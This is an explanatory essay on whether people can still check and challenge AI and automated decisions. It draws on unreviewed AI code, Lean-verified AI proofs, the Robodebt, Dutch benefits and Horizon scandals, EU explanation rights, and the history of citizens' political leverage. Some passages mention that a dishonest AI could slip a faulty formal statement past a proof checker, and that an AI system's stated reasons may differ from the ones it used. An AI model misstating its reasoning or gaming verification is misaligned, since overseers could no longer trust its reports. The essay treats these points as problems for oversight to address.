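| **Not reviewed by any person** | 11 | about 99 |

People were reviewing more code than ever, and yet about nine times as many changes went through without anyone looking at them.

No sudden drop in quality followed. The share of changes that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or quick human approvals may never have caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because their measures don't capture outages, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen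 on AI.

The pattern is weaker in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Changes with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell most clearly among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

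### 722 mathematics manuscripts

People may still be able to check AI's work in mathematics, because a computer can check some proofs completely. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which its Astra model solved or made major progress on ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with proofs in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a small program to check. None of the ten had any steps missing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many of these also have Lean proofs, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors.

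If a referee needed two weeks for each manuscript, one person would take about 28 years to read all 722, and few people are qualified to referee any given manuscript. In February, OpenAI published attempts at a set of research problems called First Proof and wrote that correctness in such work is "hard to establish without expert review". A Lean proof removes most of that work. Mathematicians can know that the conclusion follows without working through 50 pages of argument, whether the proof was written by a person, an honest AI or a dishonest one.

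People still have to read the statement that a proof checker such as Lean has verified. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean with a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime. The proof would be trivial, since 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on. Lean would correctly accept it, but the proof would only show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, which doesn't help prove Goldbach's conjecture.

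According to OpenAI's description in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments for the August results, people wrote them up with its help, and the model translated them into Lean. Because the model did the translation, an expert has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. This usually takes far less time than checking the proof, but it requires knowing the field. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* adds that a correct formal proof doesn't settle whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it.

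Mathematicians could also end up with hundreds of theorems that they know are true but cannot explain. They usually read a proof partly to find ideas for the next one. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof as a field where AI can add to general knowledge without human effort. The 722 manuscripts are an example of this, but how much they add to what people know depends on how many of them people read.

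### Remedies that researchers have tested

The tutor in the Turkish school is the best-supported example of making the learner do some of the work, because it prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a more elaborate learning system and found that people learned 0.56 standard deviations more from it than from a plain assistant (with a range of 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over an ordinary AI model set up as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both comparisons measured learning immediately afterwards.

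**Deliberate pauses.** In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were given the advice with an explanation. They still followed it fairly often, and the designs that helped them most were the ones they liked least. A company that sells AI tools would have little reason to add such pauses unless its customers demanded them.

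**Practice without AI.** The evidence is mostly indirect. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that Anna should practise deciding whole claims, not just filling in the forms.

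When the AI is good, practicing without it can lead to worse results. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in seven or eight more patients out of every 100 when they had the software. If they kept in practice by leaving it off, they would miss polyps in some patients. A doctor could avoid most of this harm by examining the bowel unaided and then looking again with AI, though that takes longer. Practice has less of a downside at the benefits agency, because reviewers can decide a claim before they see the agents' answer. This also builds in the pause that worked in the study by Buçinca and colleagues.

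**Results that a machine can check.** Lean works because mathematics has exact rules, and so do parts of a benefits decision. The agency could require its agents to state the wages, dates and section of the statute behind each decision, so that a short, fixed program could confirm that the payment follows from them. If the program handled 9,000 of the 10,000 daily decisions, the 40 reviewers could examine 200 of the remaining 1,000, or 20% instead of 2%. Those remaining cases would be the hard ones, such as disputes about "good cause", and might take longer to review than the average claim. The program would still have approved stopping the cleaner's payment, because the agents had applied the rules correctly to a wage record with the wrong date.

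## Whether decisions made by automated institutions can still be challenged

The cleaner may be the only person who knows something is wrong with her case, and she needs to be heard by someone with the power to correct it.

Official inquiries have examined three cases in which many people were in a similar position: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, and the Horizon system at the British Post Office. None involved advanced AI. Robodebt relied on simple division, the Dutch tax office combined harsh rules with a fairly basic statistical model, and Horizon was accounting software from the 1990s.

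### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme called Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would assign her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. An expert witness to the later royal commission, writing in The Conversation, called the practice completely flawed because many people on benefits don't have steady earnings.

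Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves, often by asking an employer for pay records. Robodebt left this to the recipients. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to look for payslips that were years old.

In 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that an averaged income was not a lawful basis for a debt, but the scheme went ahead. People who received a debt notice could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, and many of them won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was still running. But the tribunal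 did not publish these first-level decisions, and each one settled only the case at hand. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, but it did not. People could therefore win their own cases while the computer sent the same kind of notice to thousands of others.

Test cases brought by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, finally ended this. One client, Deanna Amato, supposedly owed more than A$2,700. When officials obtained her actual pay records, the debt fell to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful. The royal commission found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office,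 one of the bodies that should have stopped the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and may later have to prove that they were entitled to it. The tax office, which pays the benefit, punished small mistakes severely. A parent who received €10,000 in a year but could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the fees might have to repay all of it.

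The Dutch tax office used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on past cases to predict which applications were likely to contain errors. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that it had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was not told why a score was high. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the rules and the people applying them caused most of the harm.

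Parents could object to the tax office and then go to court. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Judges read the law as strictly as the tax office did. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, changed its reading only in October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed the courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament itself.

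Here too, an insider had understood the problem. In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote that the office had wronged about 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. By then the national ombudsman had published a critical report, members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten had spent years asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had made the scandal national news. The government resigned in January 2021.

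### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999 to record their sales and cash. Bugs sometimes made a branch appear to be short of money when it wasn't, and the subpostmasters who ran the branches were liable for the difference. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that the system could produce false losses, and that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that it could make such errors. Yet for practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

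The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. For the accused subpostmasters, that evidence would have been in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office, which they could not search.

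Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 in a civil case and represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. He lost, had to pay legal costs of £321,000, and went bankrupt. In criminal cases, the inquiry heard that prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Pleading guilty to false accounting gave them a better chance of staying out of prison, so many innocent people probably did so, and no court then tested the data.

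Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and they formed a campaign group that year. Eventually 555 people sued together, which let them pay for lawyers and computer experts. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The claimants settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Most of the convictions still stood until a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry and Parliament passed a law to quash them together.

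### What the three cases show about correction

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People harmed** | Unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims so far, and their children | About 1,000 convicted; about 10,000 people eligible for redress in mid-2025 |
| **Time to correct** | About three years from heavy public criticism to the halt | About five years from the case of the 300 families to the court's change of course | Almost 20 years from the first complaints to the High Court ruling, and four more to the mass quashing |
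| **What forced it** | A test case funded by legal aid | Journalists, two members of parliament, an ombudsman and parents' lawyers | A joint lawsuit, then a television drama |

The number of Robodebt victims depends on who is counted. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000. The Australian government has referred to more than 500,000 victims.

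People who worry about automated government can point out that ordinary appeals failed for years to stop these systems, even though the systems were simple and insiders knew what was wrong. Successfully challenging a more complicated system might take longer. Those who think societies can manage such dependence can answer that people with little money or influence eventually defeated two governments and a state-owned company. They can add that better software would not have prevented the worst failures, which were human, since officials ignored legal advice and withheld information.

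Both arguments are based on three cases that led to inquiries. An error that nobody exposed would not have led to one, so these cases do not show how often errors are exposed. Correction also came too late for many people. The Horizon inquiry could not rule out a real possibility that the scandal contributed to 13 suicides. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 2,434 people had yet to receive full redress.

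### If the system were usually right

The fault in each scandal could be explained in a sentence: a yearly average does not show what someone earned in March, a missing €200 does not justify taking back €10,000, and Horizon could show a loss that had never happened. Once a court accepted that explanation, thousands of decisions were overturned together. The benefits agency's AI agents are wrong in only one decision in a hundred, perhaps for a different reason each time, and no official can explain how they reach their answers. Some of the people and institutions that corrected the three scandals would be much less effective against such a system.

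Insiders would lose the most ability to challenge decisions. Palmen could write her memo because she understood what her office had done to those families. At the benefits agency, an insider might have nothing comparable to leak. Journalists would still find plenty of victims, since 100 errors a day over 250 working days is 25,000 a year. But they could tell the Horizon story because the seven subpostmasters' accounts resembled one another. If each of the agency's errors had its own cause, each of the 25,000 victims might seem merely unlucky. An outside statistician with access to the data could still detect an error that repeatedly affected the same group, such as people with two employers.

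A tribunal could be misled if the agency told it that its agents are right 99% of the time, because accuracy across all decisions is weak evidence about the ones people appeal. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a day and refuses 2,000 of them, and all 100 of its errors are wrongful refusals. Then 5% of its refusals are wrong. If half of the people who appeal were wrongly refused, a tribunal that relied on the 99% figure would turn away people who had an even chance of being right. In the Horizon litigation, the Post Office's expert also argued from how rarely bugs affected the accounts, and the judge rejected his approach.

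Courts could still ask the government for its evidence, which worked against Robodebt. A judge can rule that a model's output alone does not prove a debt without understanding the model. The burden of proof therefore matters more than the ability to explain the system, and English criminal law still wrongly places part of that burden on the person disputing a computer's output. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate in March, the presumption that computers work correctly was still in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone could dispute a system's output without proper access to the system.

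An investigator can also rerun a decision made by AI agents with one fact changed, which is impossible with a caseworker's decision. For example, the investigator could give the agents the cleaner's file again with the correct wage date and see whether the answer changes. This works only if the agency has kept the exact version of the agents that made the decision and all the data they used.

### Rights to an explanation and to a human decision

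Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In the third, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards. The benefits agency would normally rely on such a law, so the cleaner's protection would depend largely on how well the legislature wrote it.

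Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Applied to the three scandals, it would most clearly cover Robodebt's automatic notices, because Dutch officials reviewed the applications that the model had marked and people at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An institution therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every automated recommendation.

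In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked why, relying on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that the company responsible for the credit check had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

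That kind of answer would suit the cleaner. The agency could tell her that it stopped her payment because two wages appeared in one month, and that it would have paid her if one had been dated February. The court also held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

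The judgment is less helpful when nobody knows what procedure the system applied, and the reasons an AI system writes out may not be the ones it used. If the agency changed a fact the explanation relies on, reran the case and got the same answer, the explanation would be false or incomplete.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human took part in the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

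People will have to wait before they can rely on Article 86 with confidence. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits systems, whose duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawyers could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those duties. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will be difficult to use until the rules containing that definition take effect.

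### Whether a human reviewer helps

Laws often require a person to oversee an automated decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argued that the requirement can make things worse, because it lets a government adopt a faulty system and blame the official who failed to correct it. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

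Later experiments mostly support his doubts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reported that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Adding a person therefore did not prevent the discrimination.

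Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in another experiment with 1,345 civil servants, held shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can improve, but it may take a national scandal, and the effect may fade.

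People sometimes make better decisions than an algorithm would alone. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. A judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, so he has information that the score leaves out. A reviewer who sees only the file the machine used lacks this advantage, even with enough skill and time. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who could phone the cleaner's employer would probably help her more than one who could only reread her records.

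The scandals are consistent with this. Investigators, prosecutors, magistrates and juries all had a chance to question Horizon's figures before a conviction, but hardly any of them had information about the software from anyone other than the Post Office or Fujitsu.

### What governments are using now

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had been helping people obtain documents on the government's website since January, but its role in deciding tenders was still only a promise. The official decree made Rama responsible for the system, so a company that lost a contract would at least know whom to hold to account. An AI minister offers little protection against corruption if the people who control it are corrupt. In December 2025, according to press reports, a court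 put the heads of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

The United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. It is meant to use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, monitor the laws' effects and suggest changes. Officials forecast that this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Any amendment the system suggested would still have to be enacted. If the system comes to draft most new laws, people who want to dispute a rule will need to know whether a minister chose it or merely accepted the system's draft.

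In 2025 the UK government used an AI system called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials compared the results with their own. Such sorting affects whether the public is heard. If the tool had put an unusual objection under the wrong theme, the person who wrote it would probably never have known.

A British plan to let police use AI to review and summarise evidence in criminal cases carries a larger risk. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced the legislation in July 2026. An average fraud case now contains over four million documents. The plan includes pilots of tools that write the summaries, with the aim of using them in all forces in 2027.

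Prosecutors must give the defence material that might help the accused. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, a legal commentary, warns that AI could find every document containing words such as "fraud" and still miss an innocent-looking email that clears the defendant. She could not easily challenge this mistake because she would not know the email existed. Human reviewers miss such emails too, and nobody can read four million documents carefully, so AI should be compared with a hurried human search. But a lawyer can ask an officer what he looked for, while the AI's ranking of documents may depend on choices that its supplier considers confidential.

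### Where a challenge can fail

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a cycle. People send demands and complaints to institutions (input), institutions turn them into decisions (processing), and the public learns what was decided and why (feedback), which shapes what people demand next. The paper identifies seven ways AI could weaken this cycle, each of which could also defeat a challenge to the benefits agency.

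| Threat in the paper | What happens | How it could defeat a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief homogenization** | Many people rely on similar AI models, which narrows the range of arguments in public debate | Claimants' advisers all overlook the same objection |
| **Belief reinforcement** | Personal assistants agree with their users and harden their views | Officials and claimants stop taking each other's evidence seriously |
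| **Congested bureaucracy** | AI makes it nearly free to send comments and appeals | The cleaner's appeal waits behind thousands of others |
| **Epistemic flood** | Plausible material is cheaper to produce than to check | A journalist cannot tell real victims from invented ones in time |
| **Unauditable authority** | Nobody can reliably reconstruct how decisions were made | A tribunal gets an explanation it cannot test |
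| **Normative centralization** | Governments buy models with the developer's values built in | Claimants dispute a choice that no elected official made |
| **Power concentration** | Institutions need citizens less and AI suppliers more | The agency can afford to ignore the complaint |

The paper argues that all seven are already visible to varying degrees, but its support for this is uneven. Its example of congestion happened without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. The case shows how little it can take to clog an office, but not how much worse AI would make the problem, since agencies can use AI to sort what they receive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the sorting system would then determine who gets heard, and that fees or more complicated forms would mostly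 keep out people with less money.

The account of unauditable authority is the most relevant to the cleaner's case. On this account, caseworkers can be opaque too, but AI combines three difficulties: investigators cannot confirm that a model's stated reasons are its real ones, there are too many decisions to review individually, and trade secrets or contracts may keep investigators out. Better research on how models work would reduce only the first difficulty.

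For uses with serious consequences, the paper proposes safeguards that get stricter as AI plays a larger part in decisions. A court that used AI to draft internal memos would face few extra duties. If it used AI to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a person sign off on each decision and offer an appeal. The experiments on oversight suggest that human sign-off is the weakest of these safeguards.

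Records are more promising. The paper recommends that institutions log the information, instructions, sources and model version behind each decision, in a form that lets auditors compare cases and test how changing a fact would affect the decision. But claimants and their lawyers would also need a right to see these records. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and when the subpostmasters' lawyers asked for it, the Post Office's lawyers dismissed it as a red herring.

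## Whether citizens keep political influence when their work is no longer needed

A legal right to see an agency's records helps only if the government honours it. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on the idea that governments answer to citizens largely because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service.

The weaker version of this hypothesis is that being needed helps people win influence from rulers who would prefer not to share it. The stronger version is that people must remain needed to keep that influence. Fears about AI in established democracies depend on the stronger version, but most of the historical evidence concerns the weaker one.

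The best test would be a state whose need for its people fell for a reason unrelated to politics, such as an oil discovery or a new weapon. If people's political influence depends on the state needing them, it should then shrink, even where they already had the vote. Evidence against this hypothesis would be old democracies that stayed democratic after such a change, or rulers who depended heavily on their people for generations and gave them no influence.

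### Oil money and democracy

A government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing many people, and the oil industry employs few workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such governments are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 10 and checked whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Reliance on oil as heavy as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

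Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the hypothesis well, because crops bring in foreign money, as oil does, but growing them takes many workers and earns the government little directly.

The evidence on the mechanism is weaker. Countries that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, as the hypothesis predicts, but controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. The tax effect also faded when Ross allowed for a lag of two or three years, which is surprising if taxpayers' leverage shapes political systems.

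Another difficulty is that Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. One way to address this is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross did this in a check he reported in a footnote, and the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on comparisons of this kind, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income rose. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that resources might have harmed democracy in eight and helped it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

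Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The dataset begins in 1800, so most of the years it covers came before governments had the oil money.

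| Chance of becoming a democracy in a given year | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1940–1980** | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| **1981–2002** | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries had no proper comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster. An oil state could therefore become more democratic than it had been and still fall behind its neighbours.

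Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument here. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) used better revenue data and likewise found that the harm comes from the money governments receive, not from a country's resource income as such. But Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. By their own estimate, oil explains only about 3% to 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within the countries it affects.

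Others doubt that the effect is general. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Small oil-rich principalities there survived as separate states, while larger neighbours absorbed many similar principalities elsewhere, so the data overrepresent small, rich monarchies. Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies despite producing a lot of oil.

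Andersen and Ross note that other studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. The result for democracies is the most important one for the stronger version of the hypothesis. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz describe the related view that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has.

### Norway and Guyana

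When Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, it had had a constitution for 155 years, governments answerable to parliament since 1884, and votes for women as well as men since 1913. It has stayed one of the most democratic countries in the world. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy* attributes this partly to the quality of Norway's institutions and partly to the difficulty of drilling at sea, which rewarded people who could produce oil over people who only wanted a share of the money. Their *Institutions and the Resource Curse* compared many countries and found that resources raised incomes where institutions favoured producers and lowered them where institutions favoured "grabbers", but it did not examine who governs.

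Norway's experience suggests that institutions hold up better if they are in place before the oil money arrives. But the Norwegian state continued to depend on its citizens. It kept taxing them heavily, and it invests its oil revenue abroad through a fund from which governments aim to spend only about 3% a year. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that it can survive without needing its people's work.

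Guyana is a newer and less reassuring case. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies more than 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, interviewed politicians, diplomats and experts and blamed winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country rather than oil. That problem is decades older than the oil. The party eventually gave up power, but Guyana has had only a few years of oil revenue, so it is early to call the country a success.

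### How people won the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could not simply promise them money, they argue, because the threat of revolt comes and goes. A frightened government can promise generous relief, but people know it will have little reason to pay once the threat passes. The vote makes the promise believable because people can still use it when there is no threat of revolt.

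Suppose a revolt would be worth £50 to each worker over the next 20 years, but workers are strong enough to attempt one only one year in ten. The rich can afford to pay each worker at most £10 in any year. If they pay only when they are in danger, a worker can expect about £20 over the 20 years and would do better to revolt. If workers have the vote, they might get just £4 a year, but they would get it every year, or £80 in all. (The figures are invented.)

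Britain fits this account fairly well. Lord Grey, whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that places more exposed to the rural riots of 1830–31 gave more support to pro-reform politicians. But party rivalry was also a motive. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a wider reform than the Liberals had proposed, partly to outmanoeuvre them.

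Women's suffrage fits much less well. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 by petitioning, with no prospect of a revolution. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, although the economy had always needed their paid and unpaid work. Slavery is the extreme case, since planters depended completely on the people they enslaved and gave them no say. People whose work is needed have leverage only if they can withhold it together and survive the consequences.

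In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable to citizens because it outlasts the threat of revolution that produced it, which counts against the stronger version of the hypothesis. But in their later work, the rich sometimes overthrow democracy when they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes that voters impose. If AI let plotters do without soldiers, as Davidson and colleagues fear, they would have less to lose from a coup.

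### The end of the mass army

Military technology comes closer to a test of the stronger version. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth.

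When governments needed millions of soldiers, they often gave citizens something in return. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries which mobilised for the First World War raised their top tax rates far more than countries which did not.

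Many states have relied on people's military service without giving them political power. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no national parliament until 1906. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. North Korea conscripts its young people for years and gives them no political power.

The United States then ended its draft in 1973, and France discharged its last conscripts in 2001. Citizens of both countries kept the vote. Top tax rates fell in many countries during these decades, which Scheve and Stasavage connect with the end of mass warfare, so ordinary people may have lost some bargaining power over who pays for the state. But these governments still needed their citizens' taxes and labor. These cases show that democracy can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage, but AI might remove every kind within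 a few decades.

### Pensioners

Retired people do no paid work and usually pay less tax than they used to, but politicians still court them. According to the Census Bureau, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 US election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. The British government has raised the state pension in nearly every year since 2011 by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%.

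The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the American state pension helped make older people politically active. It gave them an income, time for politics and a benefit to defend. If she is right, people living on an AI-funded income might also organise to protect it.

However, pensioners live among workers, who include their children and who expect to grow old themselves. A government that abandoned pensioners would anger people whose labour it needs. Pensioners have also done badly when a government needed somebody else more. After 2010 the Greek state depended on foreign loans, and successive governments repeatedly cut pensions, although pensioners could vote throughout. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that a group can keep influence without working, but not that a whole population could.

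### How much influence people have now

The most cited attempt to measure ordinary people's political influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. The study covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

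Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once they controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to what the government adopted.

Critics reanalysed the same data. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed in about 90% of cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the original method can badly underestimate the influence of the middle. The two groups' influence is hard to separate statistically when they want much the same things.

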